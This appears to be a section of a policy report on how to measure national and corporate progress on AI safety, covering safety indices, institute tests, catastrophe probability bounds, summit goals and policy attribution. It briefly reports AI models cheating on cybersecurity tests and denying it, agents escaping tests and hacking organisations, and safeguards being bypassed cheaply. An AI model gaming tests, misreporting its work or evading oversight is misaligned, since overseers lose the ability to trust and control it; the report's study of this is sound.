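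Publishing a framework is also a low standard. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. A tracker that records only whether a framework exists would show progress but miss these weaknesses.

For the Summer 2026 edition of the index, seven reviewers assessed nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The scores run from 0 to 4.3. The table compares them with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous summer, and shows each company's change in grade since the December 2025 edition.

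| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Grade, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ to C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ to C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C to C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D to D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D to D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not included | 0.87 | D− to D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D to F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | D to F |
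| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | Not included, then F |

Whether companies have improved depends on the starting point, so someone could choose a comparison that shows either progress or decline. Six of the seven companies in both editions have raised their scores since summer 2025, but since December 2025, four of eight grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen.

Small differences mean little. The reviewers choose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute publishes only averages, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and a panel of sceptics about AI risk would probably grade differently. Another reviewer, Zeng Yi, is a leading author of three of the country assessments discussed earlier. The index is still useful for comparing companies, because the same people judge all of them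 on the same evidence.

A company's total score can also rise while its safety commitments weaken. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their systems approached certain dangers. All four still score higher than they did in summer 2025. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have created a lasting replacement. Anyone tracking intermediate outcomes should record each such commitment separately, with the date and wording of every change.

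Studies of this kind also rely heavily on what companies publish. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on another index, which measures how open developers are about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. A company's safety score can fall because it discloses less, or rise because it writes better documents, even if its practices haven't changed.

### What repeated tests show

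Public institutes can test AI systems themselves, which makes them less dependent on companies' accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems. In those tests, experts needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to get past those of another leading system released six months later.

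This is some of the best evidence of improvement in AI safety, because hours of expert effort are a clear unit and the institute measured them itself. But it compares only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. Progress was much more limited in other areas, and for systems whose weights anyone can download. The institute also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

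More capable systems didn't reliably have better safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences in safeguards mainly to how much effort and money developers put into them. This is encouraging for anyone evaluating policy, because it means safeguards can improve if something makes companies work harder on them.

Safeguards still differ widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a test of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of two models held, but testers broke those of the other two for less than $300 each. An average of the four would be misleading, because someone with harmful plans can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. A national or global measure of safeguards should therefore include the worst result as well as the average.

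A model that refused every request would get full marks on a test that only checks whether models refuse harmful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that avoids this problem by also checking whether models answer harmless requests. The index appeared on 1 December 2026, so it can't show a trend until someone repeats the same tests on later models.

Trends in test results are rare because developers seldom report results on shared safety tests. Of the seven well-known models in Stanford HAI's comparison, developers had published results on more than two of the tests considered for only one. Even a regular ranking can mislead if the models on it change. On a ranking of how often models invent facts when summarising documents, the top models' rates ranged from 1.3% to 2.9% in one year and from 1.8% to 5.4% in the next. Stanford HAI points out that the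 two lists contain different models, so the higher rates do not necessarily mean that models got worse.

Test scores also become unreliable if models cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five models it examined cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked. A better score could therefore reflect greater skill or only a shortcut. Institutes can reduce this problem by reading test records instead of relying on the final score, but that takes much longer.

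Although safeguards improved, other tests by the same institute found that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something wrong were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, December 2026). Some systems may therefore have become harder to misuse but also harder to supervise, and no single "safety" score could express both changes.

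The institute's leaders told Britain's prime minister in a letter published on 30 November that they had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would keep more powerful systems under control, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). A safeguard that was good enough for one generation of systems may not be good enough for a more capable one.

### Disasters that have not happened

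A safe system and a lucky one produce the same record until something goes wrong. If a catastrophe has probability p each year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is reasonably compatible with such a record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is still about 10% a year, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300 years without one.

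ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so widely used systems of this kind have existed for about four years. The approximation is poor for so few years, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The bound is this high because the absence of a catastrophe so far rules out very little, and it is not a forecast.

Even a highly successful policy would be almost impossible to detect by counting catastrophes. If a law halved the annual risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one would rise from 90% to 95%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be likely with or without the law. Adding more countries to the data doesn't help much, because they largely use the same models and would be exposed to the same failures.

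The 3/n rule also assumes that the risk is constant, which is hard to believe when the systems change every few months. After four years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the expected number over the whole period is about three, or 0.75 a year if the risk is constant. But if the risk doubled every year, the last year would account for 8/15 of the total, and its upper bound would be about 1.6. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore even weaker evidence that the current risk is low if the risk has been growing.

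The rule is more useful when there are many trials. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 records of its tests for signs that models were planning to underperform on purpose, and found none. If the monitor were perfect and the records independent, the true rate would probably be below 3/2,700, or about 0.1%. If the monitor caught only half of such cases, the bound would double to about 0.2%. The result applies to the models tested, and later models may behave differently.

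Observers have to use substitute measures for catastrophes. Near misses are the most concrete, because they are real events and happen more often. Tommy Shaffer-Shane, who works on policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has called on companies to report them along with minor incidents, according to Arab48. But the number of near misses matters less than how likely each one is to become a catastrophe. If there are 40 a year and one in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 4%. If the number doubles to 80 but better safeguards reduce the chance to one in 4,000, the risk falls to 2%. Nobody knows this chance for AI, and near misses are at least as prone to detection bias as incidents.

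Experts can take account of things that no database contains, such as how quickly systems are improving or how well companies are prepared. But their estimates can differ by a factor of 100, and the combined estimate then depends heavily on the method of averaging. If two experts estimate the risk at 0.1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%. Asking the same people the same question every year can at least show which way opinion is moving. However, their opinions might change because a new law is in the news, before anyone knows whether it works. It could also take centuries to find out whose estimate was best.

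A risk model divides the path to disaster into steps and estimates the probability of each one, as engineers do for nuclear reactors. Suppose a dangerous request must get past three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of attempts. But if one shared flaw defeats all three in 2% of attempts, they fail together in about 2.1% of attempts, or about 21 times as often.

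A model is useful because it makes such assumptions visible, and measurements can replace some of them. Tests could measure the failure rate of each safeguard, and near misses could reveal flaws that several safeguards share. An observer could then see which step a policy was supposed to improve and check that step directly. The total probability would still be very uncertain, because the most important shared flaws may still be undiscovered.

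## Against what goal and what starting point should progress be judged?

How well a government is doing depends partly on what it was aiming for and where it started, and people disagree about both. Even a perfect measure of harm would therefore not be enough to judge its progress.

AI safety has no equivalent of climate policy's temperature limit, partly because its risks have no common unit of measurement. The World Internet Conference sorts the risks of frontier AI into five groups: misuse and crime, false information, failures of critical systems, gradual effects on society, and catastrophes. In its view, the first three already cause considerable harm. The conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood.

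Some of these risks could be compared by expected deaths, but the comparison would be unreliable. Suppose AI causes 200 deaths a year through accidents and crime, and there is also a one-in-10-million chance each year of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people. The catastrophe then accounts for 800 expected deaths a year, four times as many as accidents and crime. If the chance is one in 100 million, it accounts for only 80. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can't show which problem is larger. It also leaves out harms such as lost jobs and wrongly refused loans.

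Countries also disagree about which harms matter. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that Western debates about fairness often focus on race and gender, while India has 22 official languages, a history of caste and more religious conflict. They also warn that policymakers may neglect harms that are hard to measure. For example, a developer can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly biased ways, which a goal that covered only insults would miss.

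### What the summits aimed for

The international AI summits provide the closest thing to a record of governments' shared goals, and the summits' aims have changed several times in three years.

At the first summit, in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI and to develop their own policies in response, which could differ by country. An observer can check whether the research and meetings took place. But the declaration sets no limit on acceptable risk, so no result could count as a failure to meet it.

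Six months later, ministers came closer to a measurable goal. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. They also said that models could pose severe risks by helping with chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the agreement as a first. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024).

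The thresholds were not among the main themes when governments met in Paris in February 2025. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the five themes of the joint statement as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the statement.

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 had wider support. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, including the United States and China. Its seven principles cover areas such as skills, access to AI resources, energy efficiency and trustworthy systems. The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs refers to a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures",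 according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026).

Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for 'safe, reliable and robust AI'* found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi declaration. It also reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had "totally" rejected global governance of AI the day before the declaration appeared. The American endorsement is therefore weak evidence of a shared safety goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive, saying the commitments were "not completely insignificant" and that he hoped countries would make them binding.

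Safety became a main focus again after AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. That September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could bring states together when AI systems crossed capability thresholds. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call doesn't specify those thresholds, although ministers had planned more than two years earlier to identify them.

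In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which is separate from the 2025 Paris statement. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They set no dates or numerical targets.

| Text | Main aims | United States | China |
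|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Shared understanding of frontier risks; national policies to address them | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity; thresholds for severe risk | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI, growth and voluntary work on trustworthy systems | Endorsed | Endorsed |
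| Call for Control, September 2026 | Mandatory tests, incident reports and a possible UN institution | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Paris, November 2026 | Common evaluations, accountability and early warning | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The only texts endorsed by both of the countries with the leading AI industries are those from Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither sets a level of risk or a deadline for reducing it. Vague aims plausibly attract more signatures, but six texts are too few to prove a pattern, and the American government changed in the middle of the series.

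Google and Meta also did not sign the November declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The aims may shift again at the next summit in the series, in Geneva in June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists the summit's two priorities as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

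It is better to report each country's results against both the newest text and what it has signed, with the date on which it accepted each goal. Using the newest text alone would mark the United States down for missing goals it had never accepted. Countries that signed nothing would have an advantage if each country were judged only against what it had signed.

### A limit on the probability of catastrophe

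The most direct goal would be a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe. Other dangerous industries have similar targets. The American nuclear regulator's benchmark is at most one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aviation authorities accept a type of failure that could destroy an airliner only if its probability is about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that AI companies also state how much risk is too much. But they would use these limits mainly to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, because they think capabilities are easier to evaluate reliably than risk. They consider regulators the most appropriate people to set the limits in the end.

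Nuclear engineers can at least partly check their benchmark, and they can test pumps and valves separately. If 400 reactors each met the benchmark exactly, they would together have a core-damaging accident about every 25 years, so a much higher accident rate would soon become obvious. For AI, the rule of thumb described earlier implies that confirming a yearly risk below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

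A government would therefore have to rely on expert estimates. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill the human race by the end of the decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly over the remaining three or four years, that is at least 2% a year, or 200 times a limit of one in 10,000. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, quoted by Casper and colleagues, argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions.

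Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong enough to rule out publishing a pass-or-fail verdict, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and that this record contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

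One alternative is to choose a goal that doesn't require estimating the probability of harm. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide that recommends strengthening society's resilience by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and preserving the capacity to adapt. A government could check some of this with exercises, for example by timing how long hospitals take to restore their computers after a simulated attack. Greater resilience would be useful whichever estimate of the risk was right. But a country can become more resilient while AI systems become more dangerous, and the ability to recover doesn't help if the damage is irreversible.

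### Red lines and required safeguards

A red line is a capability or action that governments refuse to accept. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* used the term for the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul, but the ministers' wording was weaker. Their thresholds covered risks that would be severe without safeguards, so a model could cross one and still be acceptable if its developer controlled it well. The EU's bans on certain uses of AI are closer to red lines, because companies can't make those uses legal by adding safeguards.

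It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a red line, even though the answer is yes or no. The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were worried about models that could "meaningfully assist" people in making chemical or biological weapons, and someone has to decide how much assistance is meaningful. Suppose 5 of 100 beginners complete a harmless substitute task without AI and 9 of 100 do so with AI. The difference could easily be due to chance. Even if a larger trial confirmed it, experts could disagree about whether four extra successes per 100 people were enough to cross the line.

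AI systems may already have crossed the line on evading human oversight. The ministers included getting around safeguards in their description, and the leaders behind the Call said that AI systems had recently done this during tests, as Hindustan Times reports. Once a system has crossed a red line, governments can't use the goal to tell whether the situation is getting better or worse. The goal is more useful if they also agree on a response, such as withdrawing a model until its developer has corrected the fault.

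Governments could instead require a set of safeguards for each level of capability. The World Internet Conference recommends this approach for risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse. It calls for capability thresholds set in advance, tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and a way for humans to take over or shut the system down. Several companies' safety frameworks follow the same principle. For example, a model that can explain known cyberattacks might need only filters against misuse, while one that can carry out an attack unaided might also need outside testing and stronger protection of its weights.

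An inspector would have to establish each model's level, then check that the required safeguards were present and worked. Test results are a less reliable guide to a model's level if models cheat or deliberately underperform. Checking the safeguards depends on someone knowing which ones are sufficient. Nobody may know this for the most capable systems, and then the only way to meet the goal would be not to deploy them. The goal would matter most for these systems, but companies also have the strongest reason to weaken it for them. Several companies have already weakened or dropped their own promises to pause development.

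### Goals for how developers work

The easiest goals to check concern how companies develop and release AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain this process in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. One such goal would be for independent experts to test every frontier model before release. If companies released 20 models in a year and experts had tested 12 of them beforehand, 60% of releases would have met the goal.

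The leaders behind the Call wanted this testing to be mandatory. The November declaration is much weaker, because the developers that signed it promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Under that wording, a company could leave a model untested without clearly breaking its promise.

When a model is tested also matters. OpenAI's agents hacked another organisation during an evaluation in July 2026, so a test before public release could have come too late to prevent it. A better goal would cover models before companies use them internally or give them internet access. The November signatories partly did this by committing developers to mechanisms that can shut down a model during training and internal use.

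The main objection to process goals is that governments can meet them without making anyone safer. A country could reach 100% on a testing goal even if its tests were shallow or it let companies release models that had failed. A tracker should therefore record who ran each test, how much access they had to the model and what happened afterwards.

Despite this weakness, there is a good case for starting with process goals, because pursuing them produces evidence needed for the other goals. Casper and colleagues argue that when knowledge is limited, regulation should first help people identify and study the risks. They set out 15 such objectives and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could all do substantially more. They also argue that governments shouldn't postpone transparency rules for lack of evidence, since the delay would make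 that evidence harder to get.

### Three baselines and three verdicts

A baseline is the level used to measure change. It can be the level in a past year, an estimate of the level without the policy, or a target. Suppose an index of AI harm in one country was 100 in 2023 and is 180 in 2026. Analysts estimate that it would have been 300 without the government's policy, and the government's target was 50.

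| Baseline | Calculation | Verdict | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past (100) | 180 / 100 = 1.8 | Harm is 80% higher | Do people suffer more harm than before? |
| No policy (300) | 180 / 300 = 0.6 | Harm is 40% lower | Did the policy help? |
| The target (50) | 180 / 50 = 3.6 | Harm is 3.6 times the target | Is more action needed? |

All three verdicts are correct. The government will probably quote the second and its opponents the first, so observers have good reason to choose the question before seeing the numbers. A minister deciding whether to repeal the policy needs the second verdict, because harm would have been much higher without the policy, while one deciding whether to do more needs the third. To reach the target, the government had to reduce harm by 250 points from the level expected without the policy, and it achieved 120 of them, or 48%.

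The three baselines also require different amounts of evidence. Comparing harm with a past figure requires only consistent records, although the choice of year can change the verdict. If harm was 60 in 2022, for example, it has tripled since then. Comparing it with a target requires a decision about how much harm is acceptable, but no estimate is needed once the government has published a figure.

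The no-policy figure is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe it. If the true figure was 200, the policy reduced harm by only 10%. If it was 170, harm is about 6% higher than it would have been without the policy. A report should give the range and explain the assumptions behind it.

A simple assumption is that harm grows in proportion to the use of AI. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. If harm in 2023 is set at 100, it would have risen to about 232 by 2025 on this assumption, without any change in safety. But the share of firms is a crude measure because it doesn't show how much each firm relies on AI or how dangerous its uses are.

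### When capability moves the baseline

AI systems also keep becoming more capable, so no earlier year is a stable reference point. In its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would take, was doubling roughly every eight months.

More recent results suggest faster growth. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute found newer models ahead of the earlier trend for cyber tasks. It also gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a related measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. If task length doubles every eight months, tasks become 2.8 times as long in a year, compared with about seven times as long if it doubles every 4.2 months.

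AI models' ability to complete longer tasks doesn't lead directly to more harm, because defenders can use the same models and most people never try to attack anyone. But faster growth in task length can change the estimate of how much harm would have occurred without a policy. Suppose analysts in the invented country raised that estimate from 300 to 450. The policy's estimated reduction in harm would rise from 40% to 60%, although harm itself was still 180. The revision might be right, but the government would look more successful because an assumption had changed.

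Thresholds based on computing power become outdated as training runs grow. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. If the largest training runs used four times as much computing power each year, starting from 10^25 operations in 2023, they would use 6.4 × 10^26 by 2026. California's law would then cover many models that had fallen behind as well as the leading ones, without any change in its text.

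More efficient training has the opposite effect. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and the number halves each year. By 2027 it would take 5 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. The law could therefore cover more and more models and still miss some that would once have been among the most dangerous.

Casper and colleagues defend the use of compute and cost thresholds in regulation. Developers can estimate the computing power they will use before training begins, so everyone knows in advance which rules apply. The World Internet Conference instead defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. A capability-based definition keeps up with the technology better, but someone has to test or judge each model before deciding whether to count it.

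### Keeping the record comparable

The simplest remedy is a fixed set of tests that an institute keeps secret and runs on new models every year under the same conditions. But models may learn the answers if the tests leak, and tests designed for chatbots can't show much about agents that work for days without supervision.

When an institute replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions on the same models for at least one year. It can then link the two series, as statisticians do when they update the goods in a price index. Suppose violations on the old test fall from an index of 100 in 2025 to 90 in 2026. The institute introduces a harder test in 2026 and finds 30 violations per 1,000 runs, then 24 in 2027, a fall of 20%. Applying that fall to the old index gives 72 for 2027. Linking the series is reasonable only if both tests measure the same kind of failure, which the institute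 can use the overlapping year to check.

Progress should be judged against both a fixed test, which shows whether safeguards have improved, and a goal that rises with capability, which shows whether they are keeping up with the danger. Suppose the rules for 2026 require safeguards to withstand 10 hours of expert attack, and the best system withstands 20. In 2027, more capable models raise the requirement to 60 hours, and the best system withstands 30. The best safeguards now last 50% longer, but they have gone from twice the requirement to half of it.

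The signatories of the November declaration want standards and evaluation methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", but they don't explain how to tell whether they do. A workable rule would state in advance which test results would raise the requirement and by how much. Otherwise, officials could raise it to justify a new law or lower it to protect a favoured company.

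Some goals will still need revising as people learn more. SB 53 allows for this by requiring California's technology department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update definitions such as that of a frontier model. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the Act's compute threshold. Both arrangements are sensible, but they can make figures from different years not comparable. Suppose 30 models exceed 10^26 operations and six of those exceed 10^27. If California raised its threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, a chart of models covered by the law would drop by 80%, and readers could mistake the update for deregulation. The record should show the counts under both thresholds for that year.

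The same applies to targets. If the invented government raised its target from 50 to 120, harm of 180 would be only 1.5 times the target instead of 3.6 times. The change may be justified, for example by evidence that 50 was never achievable. But the record should keep the old target next to the new one, with the date of the change, who decided it and why. If the government missed the old target before changing it, the record should still show that.

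### One goal or several?

A single headline goal has advantages. Voters can remember it, journalists can ask about it every year, and a government that misses it can't easily point to success elsewhere. With several goals, there is nearly always some good news to announce. If five unrelated measures are each as likely to improve as to worsen, at least one will improve 97% of the time.

Even so, AI safety needs several goals. A single number would require weighting harms that governments value very differently, and it would have all the problems of a composite index. A government could meet a goal that covered only catastrophes while using AI for mass surveillance, or meet one that covered only recorded injuries while neglecting a growing risk of catastrophe for years.

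A small set of goals, fixed before the results are known, would provide most of the accountability of a single goal. The set could include independent testing of every frontier model, the required safeguards at each level of capability, and a lower rate of serious incidents than in a stated year. The government could also publish expert estimates of catastrophic risk without setting a target for them. It would report every result each year without averaging them.

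If a government insists on one headline figure, the best choice is probably the share of frontier models that have the safeguards required for their capability level. The requirement rises as models become more capable, and inspectors can check it model by model. As with other measures of safeguards, the worst result should appear next to the percentage.

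## Can a change in safety be credited to a national policy?

Nobody can observe how much harm there would have been without a policy, so researchers often estimate it from another country. In a difference-in-differences study, they measure how much an outcome changed in a country that adopted a policy, then subtract the change over the same period in a country that didn't. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as a worldwide increase in the use of AI.

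The method assumes that, without the policy, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both countries, and that the policy had no effect in the second country. Both assumptions can easily be false for AI safety policy.

### When the neighbour benefits too

Suppose country R passes a law on safeguards and its neighbour N does not. Without the law, growing use of AI would have raised an index of harm by 30 points in each country. Because companies install the same safeguards everywhere, the law lowers the index by 20 points in both countries.

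| | Country R | Neighbour N |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the law | 100 | 80 |
| Harm afterwards if there had been no law | 130 | 110 |
| Harm afterwards with the law | 110 | 90 |
| Observed change | +10 | +10 |

estimated effect = (110 − 100) − (90 − 80) = 0

The method estimates the law's effect in R minus its effect in N. The law reduced harm by 20 points in both countries, so the estimated effect is zero. If the safeguards had lowered harm in N by only 10 points, the estimate would be a reduction of 10, half the true effect in R. If developers had instead moved their riskiest trials to N and raised harm there by 10 points, the estimate would be a reduction of 30, which is too large.

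This kind of spillover is partly deliberate. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act also binds companies outside the Union if their systems affect people inside it. Many supporters expected the Act to set the global standard, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts this expectation with the view that the Act is one approach among several and that regulators will learn from each other.

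The amount of spillover also depends on the kind of change a company makes. A safeguard that developers train into a model applies in every country where the model is used. A company can confine other changes to one country, as OpenAI did when it blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy in 2023.

### Too few developers, too many policies

Eight of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index belong to American or Chinese groups, and the ninth, Mistral, is French. A study of how laws affect frontier developers can therefore compare very few home countries, and one company's change of strategy could outweigh the effect of any law. Adding more countries to the data doesn't help much if their residents all use the same few models.

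Governments also tend to adopt several policies at once. For example, South Korea's AI safety institute and its AI Basic Act came a month apart, so an improvement in 2025 could be due to either or neither.

Timing also makes it hard to credit a change to a law, because companies may respond well before the law takes effect or long after. Suppose outside experts test 40% of new models before a government proposes a testing law, 60% by the day it takes effect and 65% a year later. A study that starts that day will find an increase of 5 percentage points. If the proposal also caused the earlier increase, the true effect is 25 percentage points.

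Finally, governments may act because risk is rising. Suppose harm was going to rise by 40 points in R and by 20 in N, which is why only R passed a law. If the law prevents 10 points of harm in R and has no effect in N, harm rises by 30 points in R and 20 in N. Researchers comparing the two countries would wrongly conclude that the law increased harm by 10 points. They can look for this problem by checking whether harm was following similar trends in both countries before the law, but that requires several years of earlier data.

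### Better comparisons

Staggered starting dates help because they allow comparisons within one country or company. The AI Act, for example, gives companies two extra years to meet its duties for general-purpose models if the model was already on the market when those duties began. If a company's documentation improved first for its new models and two years later for its old ones, a general trend would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison is still imperfect, since companies may take more care over new models anyway.

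A government can also stagger the dates on purpose. Suppose 1,000 employers use AI to screen job applicants, and the government can inspect only 200 of them in the first year. It could choose the 200 by lottery and compare them with the rest. A lottery would be fairer than most other ways of choosing and would produce much better evidence. It wouldn't work for frontier developers because there are too few of them.

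When no single country is a good match, researchers can build a synthetic comparison country from a weighted mix of several. Suppose companies in country R take 50 days on average to repair a reported fault, compared with 40 in country P and 65 in country Q. A mix of 60% P and 40% Q also gives 50 days. If the averages later fall to 35 days in P and 55 in Q, the mix gives 43. An average of 35 days in R would then suggest that its policy cut the average repair time by 8 days.

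In practice, researchers choose weights that reproduce R's path over several years. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't correct for spillover. R's policy may also have shortened repairs in P and Q. Countries that a policy doesn't reach probably use different AI systems, which may also make them poor matches.

### Inside the company, one link at a time

Another approach is to find out why a company changed its conduct. In the invented country from earlier, the median repair time fell from 30 days to 18 after the government introduced incident reporting. An investigator could ask for records of the decisions behind that fall. A memo that ordered faster repairs and cited the new reporting duty would be good evidence that the law contributed, while a contract in which a large customer had already demanded repairs within 20 days would be evidence against that. The dates matter as much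 as the stated reasons, because a company may cite a law to justify something it had already planned.

Companies have reasons not to keep such documents. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help the other side in a lawsuit. The lack of a memo about a danger is therefore weak evidence that nobody noticed it. Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to document their risk management and give regulators the unredacted version, which would also make this kind of tracing easier.

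Each step between a policy and a change in harm also needs its own test. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) is a useful model, although it concerns a writing tool rather than a law. Only users in some countries had access to the tool. The study compared petitions from the 65 weeks before the tool arrived with those from the 11 weeks after, 279,131 in total. The petitions' texts changed but their outcomes did not improve, so measuring only the texts might have made the tool look like a success.

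For an AI safety law, researchers could at least establish whether companies ran more tests, even if they couldn't measure the effect on harm.

### What climate researchers could do

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (*Science*, 2024), Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues first searched for sudden large falls in emissions and then looked for policies that could explain them, reversing the usual order of a policy study. The study covered about 1,500 policy adoptions and tightenings in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022.

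The researchers examined each country's emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport separately. They used a statistical model to predict emissions based on economic output, population, weather and each country's own trend. An algorithm then searched for breaks, or points where a country's emissions dropped relative to a comparison group. The researchers didn't give the algorithm any information about which countries had adopted policies or when.

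The study found 69 breaks, with an average reduction of 19.4%. For 63 of them, at least one government had adopted or tightened a relevant policy within a two-year interval around the break. Effect sizes were very similar when the study used synthetic comparison countries.

The 63 matches are weaker evidence than they look, because a policy would often fall close to a break by chance. If the 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each sector of each country would have a new or stricter policy about every 2.7 years. A randomly chosen date would then have a policy in the same year or an adjacent one about two thirds of the time. For a policy within two years either way, the figure is 84%, compared with 91% for the actual breaks. This is only a rough check, because real policies come in clusters, which makes chance matches less common. The falls relative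 to other countries are more convincing evidence than the matches.

Most of the matched breaks (70%) coincided with two or more policies. For example, British electricity emissions had downward breaks in 2015 and 2016, after the government had set a minimum carbon price in 2013. Earlier research gave most of the credit to that price. But the government had also announced a coal phase-out, tightened air pollution standards and supported renewable energy, and Stechemesser and colleagues can't rule out that one policy caused most of the fall. The small number of breaks doesn't show that the other policies failed, because the method can detect only large effects, of at least 4.5% to 13%.

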